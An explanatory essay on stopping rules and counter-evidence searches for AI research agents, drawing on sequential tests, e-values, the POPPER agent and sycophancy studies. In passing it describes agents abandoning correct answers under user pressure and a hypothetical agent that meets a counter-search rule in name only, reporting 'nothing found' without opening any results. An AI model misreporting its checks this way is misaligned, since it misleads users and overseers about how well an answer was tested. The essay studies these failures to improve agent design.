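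They tested it on two versions of a search agent with opposite faults. The smaller one, with 3 billion parameters, rarely stopped by itself and used its full budget of eight rounds on 78–88% of questions. When the list came from the dataset's own annotations, stopping the agent once the list was complete cut its rounds by 20–45%, depending on the dataset. When a model wrote the list from the question alone, as it would have to in practice, the reduction was only 2–18%. Accuracy changed little in either case.

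The larger agent, with 7 billion parameters, stopped by itself on nearly every question, but on 51–79% of questions it still lacked at least one listed fact when it stopped. On the 511 HotpotQA questions where it had stopped too soon, Roh and Han made the agent continue until the list was complete or its eight rounds ran out. Accuracy on these questions rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Averaged over all questions, including those where they didn't intervene, accuracy rose by 2.7 to 8.2 points on the three datasets. The gains were nearly as large with lists that a model had written.

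Roh and Han argue that the list works better than searching more, because it reached 32.3% while running all eight rounds gave 31.1%. That difference is about six questions out of 511, so a safer reading is that the agent had been stopping too soon, and that the list recovered the lost accuracy with less searching than a fixed budget of eight rounds.

The method was much less useful outside small collections of paragraphs that were certain to contain the answer. When the smaller agent searched all of Wikipedia, the list was complete on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 67.6% in the small collections. The agent was right on 39% of the questions with a complete list and 11% overall, so a complete list still indicated that an answer was more likely to be correct.

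For contested questions, the wording of the list matters a great deal. "Find the largest placebo-controlled trial and its result" is neutral, because either a positive or a negative result would satisfy it. If the item is instead "Find a trial showing that the supplement improves sleep", an agent that searches until it finds a match will continue past every negative trial and stop at the first supportive one. The developer would then have built direction-dependent stopping into the software. HotpotQA questions have one agreed answer, so neither this experiment nor the Salesforce one tests for that mistake.

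### Sequential tests

Fixed budgets waste effort because they do not adjust to the strength of the evidence. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that does. After every observation, the researcher updates the likelihood ratio of hypothesis X to hypothesis Y. The test ends in favour of X if the ratio rises to an upper limit $A$, ends in favour of Y if it falls to a lower limit $B$, and otherwise continues.

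The limits come from the error rates that the researcher is willing to accept. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of choosing X when Y is true, and $\beta$ the probability of choosing Y when X is true. Consider all the records that end in favour of X. Their total probability is $1-\beta$ if X is true and $\alpha$ if Y is true. Each of these records ends with a likelihood ratio of about $A$, so the first total must be about $A$ times the second. The same reasoning gives $B$:

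$$A \approx \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B \approx \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

For error rates of 5% each, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

Suppose each document independently supports the right answer 60% of the time, so that it multiplies or divides the likelihood ratio by 1.5. An agent that follows Wald's test stops when either answer leads by eight documents, because $1.5^8$ is about 26 and a lead of seven falls just short of the threshold. It will be wrong 3.8% of the time and read 37 documents on average. A fixed budget with the same error rate would need about 75 documents. If each document instead multiplies or divides the ratio by five, a lead of two is enough, and the agent reads fewer than three documents on average.

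By these numbers, the verdicts in the ten-document search were weak. If the documents are right 60% of the time, Wald's test will finish within ten documents in only about 5% of searches. In the rest, an agent required to keep to 5% error rates would have to report that the evidence was inconclusive.

Checking after every observation is often impractical in a medical trial, so statisticians developed group-sequential tests, which allow a few planned looks at the data and set a significance threshold for each. For five looks and an overall error rate of 5%, Stuart Pocock's version uses a p-value threshold of about 0.016 at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's version is much stricter at first, with thresholds of about 0.000005 and 0.0013 at the first two looks, but its threshold rises to 0.041 at the last. A trial can therefore end early if the effect is very large, and the final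 threshold is still close to the 0.05 that would apply without earlier looks.

The same idea works in the ten-document search. Suppose the agent looks after the sixth document, stops only if X leads by at least four, and otherwise reads all ten. X then wins 38.3% of the verdicts, compared with 37.7% when the agent always reads all ten. Stopping early has little effect on the result because a lead of four after six documents is rarely lost. The calculation holds only if the agent keeps to the planned looks, so it no longer applies if the user asks for ten more documents because the verdict is disappointing.

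### Betting against a hypothesis

With e-values, researchers don't need to plan in advance when they will look at the data. Chugg and colleagues explain an e-value as the payoff from a one-dollar bet against a hypothesis, where the bet would not make money on average if the hypothesis were true. If the hypothesis is that a supplement does nothing, a suitable bet pays $1.50 if the next person sleeps better with the supplement and 50 cents if they sleep better with the placebo. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average payoff is one dollar.

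A gambler who bets all the winnings from each person on the next has $1.5^9 \times 0.5^3$, or about $4.80, after nine successes and three failures. This equals the likelihood ratio from the twelve sleepers in the earlier section, because a likelihood ratio against a hypothesis that fixes every probability is an e-value. The bet also tests the vaguer hypothesis that the supplement doesn't help and may do harm. If the chance of sleeping better with it is $\theta$, the average payoff on a one-dollar bet is $0.5 + \theta$, which is at most one dollar when $\theta$ is one-half or less.

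The 1/k bound applies to the gambler's money, so if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. A researcher can therefore check the result after every participant, stop when the money reaches $20, or pass the study to someone else who continues it for their own reasons. The bound holds as long as each bet is fair given everything that has happened so far, and nobody uses future results to decide when to stop.

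The guarantee doesn't hold for someone who makes many separate bets and reports the best. Suppose a $1 bet pays $20 with probability 1 in 20 and otherwise nothing. Its average payoff is $1, so it gives a valid e-value. A researcher who stakes a new dollar every day for two weeks has a 51% chance of at least one $20 payoff. A researcher who has to reinvest the same money loses everything at the first failure, so the chance of ever holding $20 is only 5%.

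A small e-value isn't necessarily evidence that the hypothesis is true. A gambler who never bets against the hypothesis makes no money, even if it is false. If a search ends without reaching the threshold, the agent should normally report that it hasn't refuted the hypothesis, not that it has confirmed it.

### An agent that tests hypotheses with e-values

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a research agent built around this idea and named after the philosopher Karl Popper. It tests a general claim, such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (an immune system protein), by trying to refute the claim that there is no such relationship.

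First, a language model proposes a specific test. It can see the names and descriptions of the available data tables but not the data. For ZAP70, one proposal was to test whether the gene's activity rises and falls with that of interleukin-2 genes across different tissues. The model criticizes and revises its proposal, and a second model checks that the test is relevant. Next, another agent writes and runs the code for the analysis and reports a p-value. POPPER converts this into an e-value with the formula

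$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

When there is no relationship, a valid p-value is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold as a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and this formula averages exactly 1 over such random numbers. The published example fits $\kappa = 1/2$, which gives $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A p-value of 1 then gives an e-value of 0.5, and a p-value of 0.05 gives only 2.2.

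Finally, POPPER multiplies the e-values and stops if the product reaches $1/\alpha$. Huang and colleagues set $\alpha$, the accepted false positive rate, at 10%, so the threshold was 10. If the product is lower, POPPER designs another test, up to a limit of three or five tests depending on the dataset.

For ZAP70, the first test gave $p = 1$ and reduced the product to 0.5. The second gave $p = 0.0088$, an e-value of 5.3, and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth gave $p = 0.00047$, an e-value of about 23, and POPPER stopped with a reported product of 30.8. (Multiplying the three e-values gives about 61. The reported figure is half that, as it would be if the failed test had counted as $p = 1$. Either number is well above 10.)

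POPPER stops early only when it finds support for the claim, so it is as one-sided as the agent that waits for X to lead by two. In theory this is harmless because the threshold already allows for it, but that allowance makes the test demanding. To reach a product of 10, a single test would need a p-value of 0.0025, or two tests would each need a p-value of 0.025.

Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of the data so that no real relationships remained. They used DiscoveryBench (a collection of 86 published findings from several sciences) and two sets of claims about genes that regulate immune proteins.

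| Version | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | False positives, interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Combines p-values by Fisher's method instead of using e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| No relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Language model estimates the likelihood ratio | 15.2% | 1.6% | 18.0% |

POPPER's false-positive rates are close to the 10% target, and the slight excess on DiscoveryBench is well within the variation between runs. POPPER supported 64%, 58% and 59% of the true claims in the three sets (its power), while an ordinary coding agent that also kept its false positives under control supported 38%, 1% and 2%. Nine specialists in computational biology and statistics did about as well as POPPER on the interleukin-2 claims but took nearly ten times as long, although nine people are too few for a precise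 comparison.

These results are for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is now an old model. With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, the false positive rate was 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on the interleukin-2 claims. The mathematics was the same, but the guarantee depends on assumptions that a weak model can break:

1. If the general claim is false, there must be no effect in any of the specific tests either. Otherwise the agent can correctly find an effect that has nothing to do with the claim.
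2. Each p-value must be valid given everything the agent has already seen. The agent can't choose a test because it has looked at the data and knows the result will be good.
3. The decision to stop can depend only on results the agent already has.

The relevance check matters so much because of the first assumption. The checker was fairly lenient. It rated 85% of a sample of tests as strongly implied by the claim, while human raters gave that rating to 77%. When Huang and colleagues examined POPPER's mistakes, they found that the most common cause was misinterpreting a p-value (36%), and that 17% came from tests that broke the first assumption.

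The second assumption is doubtful because the datasets are public, and the model may have learned from published papers which tests give significant results in them. Hiding the data doesn't help if the model remembers the findings. The experiment couldn't detect this problem because shuffling the columns destroys the relationships the model might remember, so the measured false positive rates show how POPPER behaves on unfamiliar data.

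### Why agreeing pages and stated confidence aren't e-values

Applying the same method to an ordinary web search would mean multiplying together a number for each page and stopping when the product reaches 20. This requires each number to be an e-value, so its average must be at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. To check that for web pages, one must know how often favourable pages appear when the favoured answer is false.

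Suppose an agent is trying to refute the hypothesis that a supplement does nothing. It starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 for every favourable page and by 0.5 for every unfavourable one. This is fair if half of the pages would be favourable even if the supplement did nothing. But the agent searches for "supplement sleep benefits", and 80% of the pages it finds would be favourable even if the supplement were useless. The average multiplier is then $0.8 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5$, or 1.3. After ten pages the average total is nearly 14 instead of 1, and if the agent continues for long enough, its total is certain to pass 20.

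If the agent knew about the 80%, it could use fair multipliers, such as the 1.125 and 0.5 from the earlier example. It would then need 26 favourable pages in a row to pass 20. In practice nobody knows this percentage, and it changes with every query the agent writes.

Copied pages break the rule even when the query is neutral. A copy of a favourable page the agent has already read is certain to be favourable too, so its average multiplier is 1.5. The bets are fair only if the agent recognizes the copies and leaves them out.

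A model's stated confidence fails for a similar reason. An agent that says it is 95% sure is claiming odds of 19 to 1, but nothing limits how often it makes that claim when it is wrong. If it does so on a fifth of the questions where its answer is false, its claimed odds across those questions average at least $0.2 \times 19$, or 3.8. In POPPER's results, when a language model estimated the strength of the evidence itself, false positives rose well above the 10% target on two of the three sets and fell far below it on the third.

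Calibration helps, but the agent still has to separate the evidence from what it believed beforehand. If a calibrated agent started at odds of 4 to 1 and is now 95% sure, the evidence has multiplied its odds by only 4.75. The agent also can't multiply the confidence it states after one document by the confidence it states after the next, because the second figure already takes the first document into account. And calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. An agent that is well calibrated on suppliers and safety certificates may not be when the question is whether a supplement improves sleep.

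## Requiring a search for counter-evidence

An agent can keep to any budget or stopping rule and still search only for "supplement sleep benefits" and variations on it. To prevent this, a developer can require a counter-search, a search for evidence against the answer the agent is about to give. The idea comes from psychology, where similar instructions have helped people. In research agents, it has helped some models overcome a user's wrong suggestion but made another model less accurate.

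### What the rule has to specify

An instruction to "look for evidence against your answer" doesn't specify what triggers the search, who writes the query, how many documents the agent must open, or what it may conclude if it finds nothing.

The simplest rule is to search for counter-evidence whenever the agent drafts an answer, and *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) does this by running a second search after every draft. A long search may need earlier checks, because an agent that adopts a wrong candidate can spend dozens of steps building on it. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the agent's candidates at regular checkpoints. In one log, the agent had identified the company in a question as Alibaba. The check showed that Alibaba's listing year and the details of its finance chief didn't fit, and the agent switched to VNET, which was correct.

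An agent that favours an answer may not be the best one to write the queries that test it. Huang and Deng's program uses a template. It searches for the original question again, then for the question with the draft answer added, and for some kinds of question also for the draft answer alone. Dou and colleagues have the queries written by separate copies of the model, which haven't followed the search that led to the candidate answer. The checker in *FineVerify* (2026) writes its own queries, and may use the agent's explanation to write them but not as evidence.

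Separate checkers don't help on every benchmark. When Dou and colleagues added them to a small untrained model, its average score on five benchmarks rose from 51.8 to 55.5, but its score on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, fell from 65.0 to 62.1. The largest gain was on a benchmark that involves collecting long lists of facts. Collecting facts has little to do with refuting a favoured answer, so some of the improvement probably came from extra searching. Training the model to use the checks raised the average to 64.7.

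A rule requiring an agent to search for counter-evidence should count the documents it opens, not all those its searches return. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) put a page containing the right answer at the top of two agents' first search results, and the agents often didn't open it.

*Return or Revise?* (2026) explicitly requires the model to keep its candidate answer if the evidence is insufficient, irrelevant, ambiguous or conflicting. The model may replace it only if the evidence clearly supports another. Huang and Deng's method also keeps the draft by default. On 4,326 short factual questions, it changed 5.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers. Of those changes, 180 helped and 8 did harm, and accuracy rose from 63.7% to 67.7%.

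Keeping the draft makes sense when most drafts are right, but it settles every conflict in the draft's favour. If the draft is the answer the user hoped for, the rule has the same fault as the agent that read exactly ten documents and decided every tie in favour of X. Dou and colleagues avoid this by allowing a candidate to be rejected, to survive or to remain uncertain.

### "Consider the opposite" and Wason's number game

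In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people with firm views on capital punishment to evaluate studies of whether it deters murder. Telling people to be fair and unbiased did little to stop them from favouring the studies they agreed with. The researchers had more success with a strategy they called "considering the opposite", in which they told people to ask themselves at each step whether they would have made the same judgment if the same study had come out the other way.

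In 1960, Peter Wason studied how people choose their evidence. He told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, and they tried to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and tests only sets that match it, such as 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, will be told each time that the numbers fit and will never learn that the guess is too narrow.

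According to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule. Those six had made 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that fitted it. The ratio was 0.24 for participants whose first announcement was wrong.

In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that testing cases that fit a guess isn't always a bias. Suppose the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the true rule is "numbers that go up by two". Testing 1-5-9, which fits the guess, gets a "no" and refutes it. Testing 9-5-1, which doesn't fit the guess, also gets a "no", which is consistent with the guess. So the better test depends on whether the guess is broader or narrower than the true rule, which the person guessing doesn't know.

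The objection applies to search queries too. One of Huang and Deng's questions asked who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the draft answer was Collin Roesler. Searches that included Roesler's name returned a list of winners with Annick Bricaud as the 2018 recipient. A query that names the favoured answer can therefore be a fair test if the results could contradict that answer. A search for "supplement sleep success stories" is a poor test because it will find success stories whether or not the supplement works.

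Naming the draft answer may not be what makes Huang and Deng's method work, though. On 300 questions from HotpotQA, a version that repeated only the original question did about as well.

### Language models play the game

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's game for language models. In each of a game's 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess at the hidden rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the rule. They tested eleven models, counting three twice because those were run both with and without written reasoning before each move. Most models proposed far more triples that fitted their guesses than triples that did not.

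The experimenters also tried two instructions that had helped people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of an example and test numbers that are opposite in that respect. Dual-Goal tells it to find two rules, one for sets labelled DAX and one for sets labelled MED. The MED sets are just those that break the hidden rule, but the second label gives the model a reason to propose numbers that don't fit its idea of DAX.

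The table shows the average share of games in which a model guessed the rule.

| Models | No extra instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with written reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues report that the instructions raised success from 42% to 56% for the six models with written reasoning, averaged across those models and both instructions. For the other five models, one instruction helped a little and the other did some harm.

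Models that made more contradictory tests tended to succeed more often, but the ratio of contradictory to fitting tests doesn't fully explain the gains from Think-in-Opposites. When Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised its ratio from 0.14 to 0.54 and its success rate from 41% to 61%. QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59%, though its ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37.

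Klayman and Ha's objection also applies to some of these games. In one, the hidden rule was "all prime numbers" and one of the starting examples was 97-67-37. If a model guesses "decreasing numbers" and tests 90-50-10, the answer is "no", which shows that the guess was wrong, yet this is still counted as a fitting test in the ratio.

The game measures how models choose tests, not when they stop. A model that had settled on a rule by the third round still had to play the other 42, and it succeeded if any of its 45 guesses was right. Wason's participants could announce a rule at any time, so some of their failures may have come from stopping too early. A research agent can also stop at any time, and it usually gives only one answer.

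### Two instructions for research agents

Xiao and Yu tried something similar with search agents, in their experiment where the user suggests a wrong author. One instruction was to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering. The other was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The table shows, in percentage points, how each instruction changed the results when the suggested author was wrong.

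| Model | Seek opposing evidence: opened counter-evidence | Seek opposing evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
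| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

When instructed to seek opposing evidence, Sol regained 40 of the 42 points it had lost because of the user's suggestion. Sol had been failing to find that evidence, and the instruction made it search for it.

GLM-5 gained 30.1 points while opening almost no more counter-evidence than before. It had usually opened that evidence already, so the instruction probably changed how it weighed what it read. The gain was larger than the 21.2 points it had lost to the wrong seed. Some of it may have come from choosing an author more often, since GLM-5 had declined to choose one in about a fifth of its runs, with or without the seed.

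The instruction to read both sides was less effective, perhaps because it covers only answers the agent has already seen. An agent whose queries all contain the user's candidate may see no other answer, and can then comply by opening one document that agrees with the user. The instruction did not clearly improve Qwen3-Next's reading or accuracy, even though this model should have been the ideal case, because its searches had often returned counter-evidence that it did not open.

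MiniMax M2.5 got worse under both instructions. One possible reason is that "evidence against the leading hypothesis" counts against the user's view only if the agent favours that view. An agent that has provisionally picked the right author will look for documents that credit the wrong one, and in this experiment there were three. Xiao and Yu's results don't show whether this happened.

They describe these tests as exploratory and ran them only with a wrong suggestion as the seed, so it is unknown how often the same instructions would lead an agent to abandon a correct one.

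### Pursuing several answers at once

A counter-search starts from one favoured answer and treats everything else as an objection to it. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes HypoSearch, a system that instead searches separately on several possible answers. When a question seems to have more than one plausible direction, the model proposes up to five. A separate branch explores each within a limited budget and may abandon its starting idea if the evidence points elsewhere. Each branch reports what it found for and against, and what it couldn't resolve. A final step compares the reports and either answers or starts another round.

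No branch can end the whole search by finding support for its own candidate, so the design should reduce direction-dependent stopping as well as one-sided querying. Zhou and colleagues measured neither. They compared accuracy and cost with those of a single search and of five independent searches, from which they took either the most common answer or the one with the highest stated confidence. These are the scores on a small subset of BrowseComp:

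| Model | One search | Five independent searches, better method | HypoSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K25 | 58.3% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 46.7% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.3% | 61.7% | 63.3% |

Most of HypoSearch's improvement over a single search came from searching more, since it beat five independent searches by less than two points. Every score in the table is a multiple of one-sixtieth, which suggests that the subset had 60 questions and that its lead was one question for each model. The saving in tool calls is clearer. With Kimi-K25, HypoSearch used about 132 per question, compared with about 205 for five full searches.

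Exploring alternatives helps most when agents tend to start in the wrong direction. Zhou and colleagues traced about 78% of failed searches on BrowseComp to poor early exploration, but only about 6% on GAIA, where agents more often went wrong when combining the evidence. The method also works only if the right answer is among the proposals or a branch happens to find it. If a user's suggestion influenced all five proposals, the branches might differ much less than they appear.

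### How much a counter-search proves

Most true claims have critics, so a counter-search will often find something even when the favoured answer is right. Suppose it finds something against X 90% of the time when X is false and 70% of the time when X is true. The likelihood ratios are

$$\frac{P(\text{find something} \mid X \text{ false})}{P(\text{find something} \mid X \text{ true})} = \frac{0.9}{0.7} = \frac{9}{7}, \qquad \frac{P(\text{find nothing} \mid X \text{ true})}{P(\text{find nothing} \mid X \text{ false})} = \frac{0.3}{0.1} = 3.$$

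Suppose an agent starts at even odds on X. If it searches for counter-evidence and finds some, that favours "false" by only 9 to 7, so the agent should be 44% confident in X. If it finds none, that favours X by 3 to 1, so it should be 75% confident.

If the agent had good reason to be 80% sure of X beforehand, finding something should lower its confidence only to 76%. An agent that instead switches to the other answer whenever it finds an objection will be badly wrong. It keeps X in 30% of the cases where X is true and rejects it in 90% of the cases where X is false, so it is right only

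$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 42\%$$

of the time. Without the counter-search, it would have been right 80% of the time.

This calculation uses only the fact that the search found something, so an agent that also reads what it found can do better. A large, well-run trial with a negative result may be ten times as probable if the supplement is useless as if it works, whereas a complaint on a forum is likely to turn up either way. The rule should therefore require the agent to judge how strong the objection is before changing its answer.

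There is some direct evidence that stricter checks reject good information along with bad. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a mix of correct and incorrect hints on 500 maths problems. One checking method blocked every incorrect hint but also rejected 12% of the correct ones. This reduced accuracy little, because the model could work out the answer itself. A research agent that wrongly rejects a document can't always work out the information it contained.

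### Searches in name only

Finding no counter-evidence to a claim X is strong evidence for X only if the search was good. Suppose a careless search finds counter-evidence 10% of the time when X is false and 5% of the time when X is true. Finding none then barely supports X, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95 to 0.90, or about 1.06 to 1.

An agent required to search for counter-evidence could type "supplement sleep criticism", open none of the results, and report that it looked for opposing evidence and found none. This would comply with the rule and make its report more persuasive.

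*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) classifies the checks that agents run on their own computer work by whether they expose an error, support the work or produce no effective result. The classification depends on the check's output, not on what the agent later claims about it. This scheme would also suit counter-searches. A counter-search that returned only irrelevant pages would count as having no effective result, and the agent couldn't cite it in support of its answer.

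A developer could also test the quality of the required searches by planting strong counter-evidence in a candidate pool and counting how often the agent opens it. If the agent opens it in only 20% of runs, a report of "nothing found" is weak evidence that no counter-evidence exists.

Even an agent that obtains the evidence may not use it. Pagadala and colleagues gave two agents a decisive passage directly, so they didn't have to find or open it. This raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with an uninformative passage. But Nemotron still used up its search budget without answering in 19 of 51 runs. In a separate test with no searching, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points when a user insisted on a wrong answer, even though the passages it was given contained the right one.

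### False balance

A rule that requires sources on both sides can make lopsided evidence look evenly divided. Suppose an agent reads twelve independent documents, nine for X and three against, and each is right 60% of the time. Together they favour X by $1.5^6$, or about 11 to 1. If the agent then cites one document from each side, the evidence will look balanced to its reader.

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) provides the closest measurement, though it did not require models to search. When the user stated a false belief, telling the models not to go along with it cut the rate at which they abandoned correct answers for that belief by up to 6.5 points. But in some cases, the instruction also turned correct answers into "uncertain", which avoids agreeing with the user but is no more useful.

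To avoid false balance, an agent can report how many documents it found on each side and which query returned each one. An unfavourable page should count for less if it came from a search for counter-evidence than if it came from a neutral search, just as a favourable page should count for less if it came from a search for benefits.

### Training agents to resist

A counter-search depends on the model's ability to change its answer when the evidence warrants it. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that training a model not to give in to its user can damage this ability.

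Four small open models answered questions and received one of two replies to each answer. When a model was right, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it was wrong, it received a reference note with evidence for the right answer. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

On a set of fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1-8B to withstand pressure made it give in 32.9 points less often, but also made it correct itself 53.7 points less often after reading the evidence. On questions about obscure people and things, however, the same kind of training reduced giving in by 41.9 points and increased corrections by 9.6 points.

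After training on both goals together, Llama gave in 26.4 points less often on the fact-checking questions than it had before training, and was no worse at correcting itself. Across all four models and four sets of questions, however, joint training failed to improve both abilities in 7 of 16 cases. Ma and colleagues also found that the parts of the networks involved in the two behaviours overlap substantially, which would help explain why changing one so often affects the other.

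These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters and didn't search, so larger research agents may separate the two behaviours better. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the balance between caving in and correcting errors also depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers. Even so, anyone who trains an agent against sycophancy should test whether it can still change its mind when a search for counter-evidence succeeds.

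### Checking only welcome answers, or every answer

A developer could require a counter-search only when the evidence favours the answer the user wants. One reason to do this is that people already scrutinize unwelcome results without being told to, as Ditto and Lopez's volunteers did when they repeated the saliva test. If agents behave the same way, the requirement would even out the scrutiny, but otherwise it would bias the search against the answer the user wants.

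The ten-document search shows both possibilities. Suppose an agent favours X and, before giving any definite answer, must open two more documents, each again equally likely to support X or Y. If its answer no longer leads by at least two documents, it reports a tie.

| Agent's stopping rule | When the check applies | Verdict X | Verdict Y | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when either answer leads by 2 | Never | 48.4% | 48.4% | 3.1% |
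| Stops when either answer leads by 2 | Before answering X | 36.3% | 48.4% | 15.2% |
| Stops when either answer leads by 2 | Before answering X or Y | 36.3% | 36.3% | 27.3% |
| Stops only when X leads by 2 | Never | 54.9% | 32.2% | 12.9% |
| Stops only when X leads by 2 | Before answering X | 41.2% | 32.2% | 26.6% |
| Stops only when X leads by 2 | Before answering X or Y | 41.2% | 28.2% | 30.6% |

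For the agent that stops only for X, checking X alone cuts X's advantage over Y from 22.7 points to 9.0, while checking both answers cuts it only to 13.0. But when an agent treats the answers equally, checking X alone makes it answer Y 12 points more often than X, whereas checking both doesn't make it favour either answer.

The better choice therefore depends on how biased the agent already is, which developers rarely know. Checking only welcome answers also requires the software to identify which answer is welcome. This is easy when a user says "I'm convinced it helps", but much harder when the agent has formed its own expectation. Developers can require a check before every definite answer without either piece of information, but the agent then has to read more on questions where nobody had a favourite, and more reports end in a tie.
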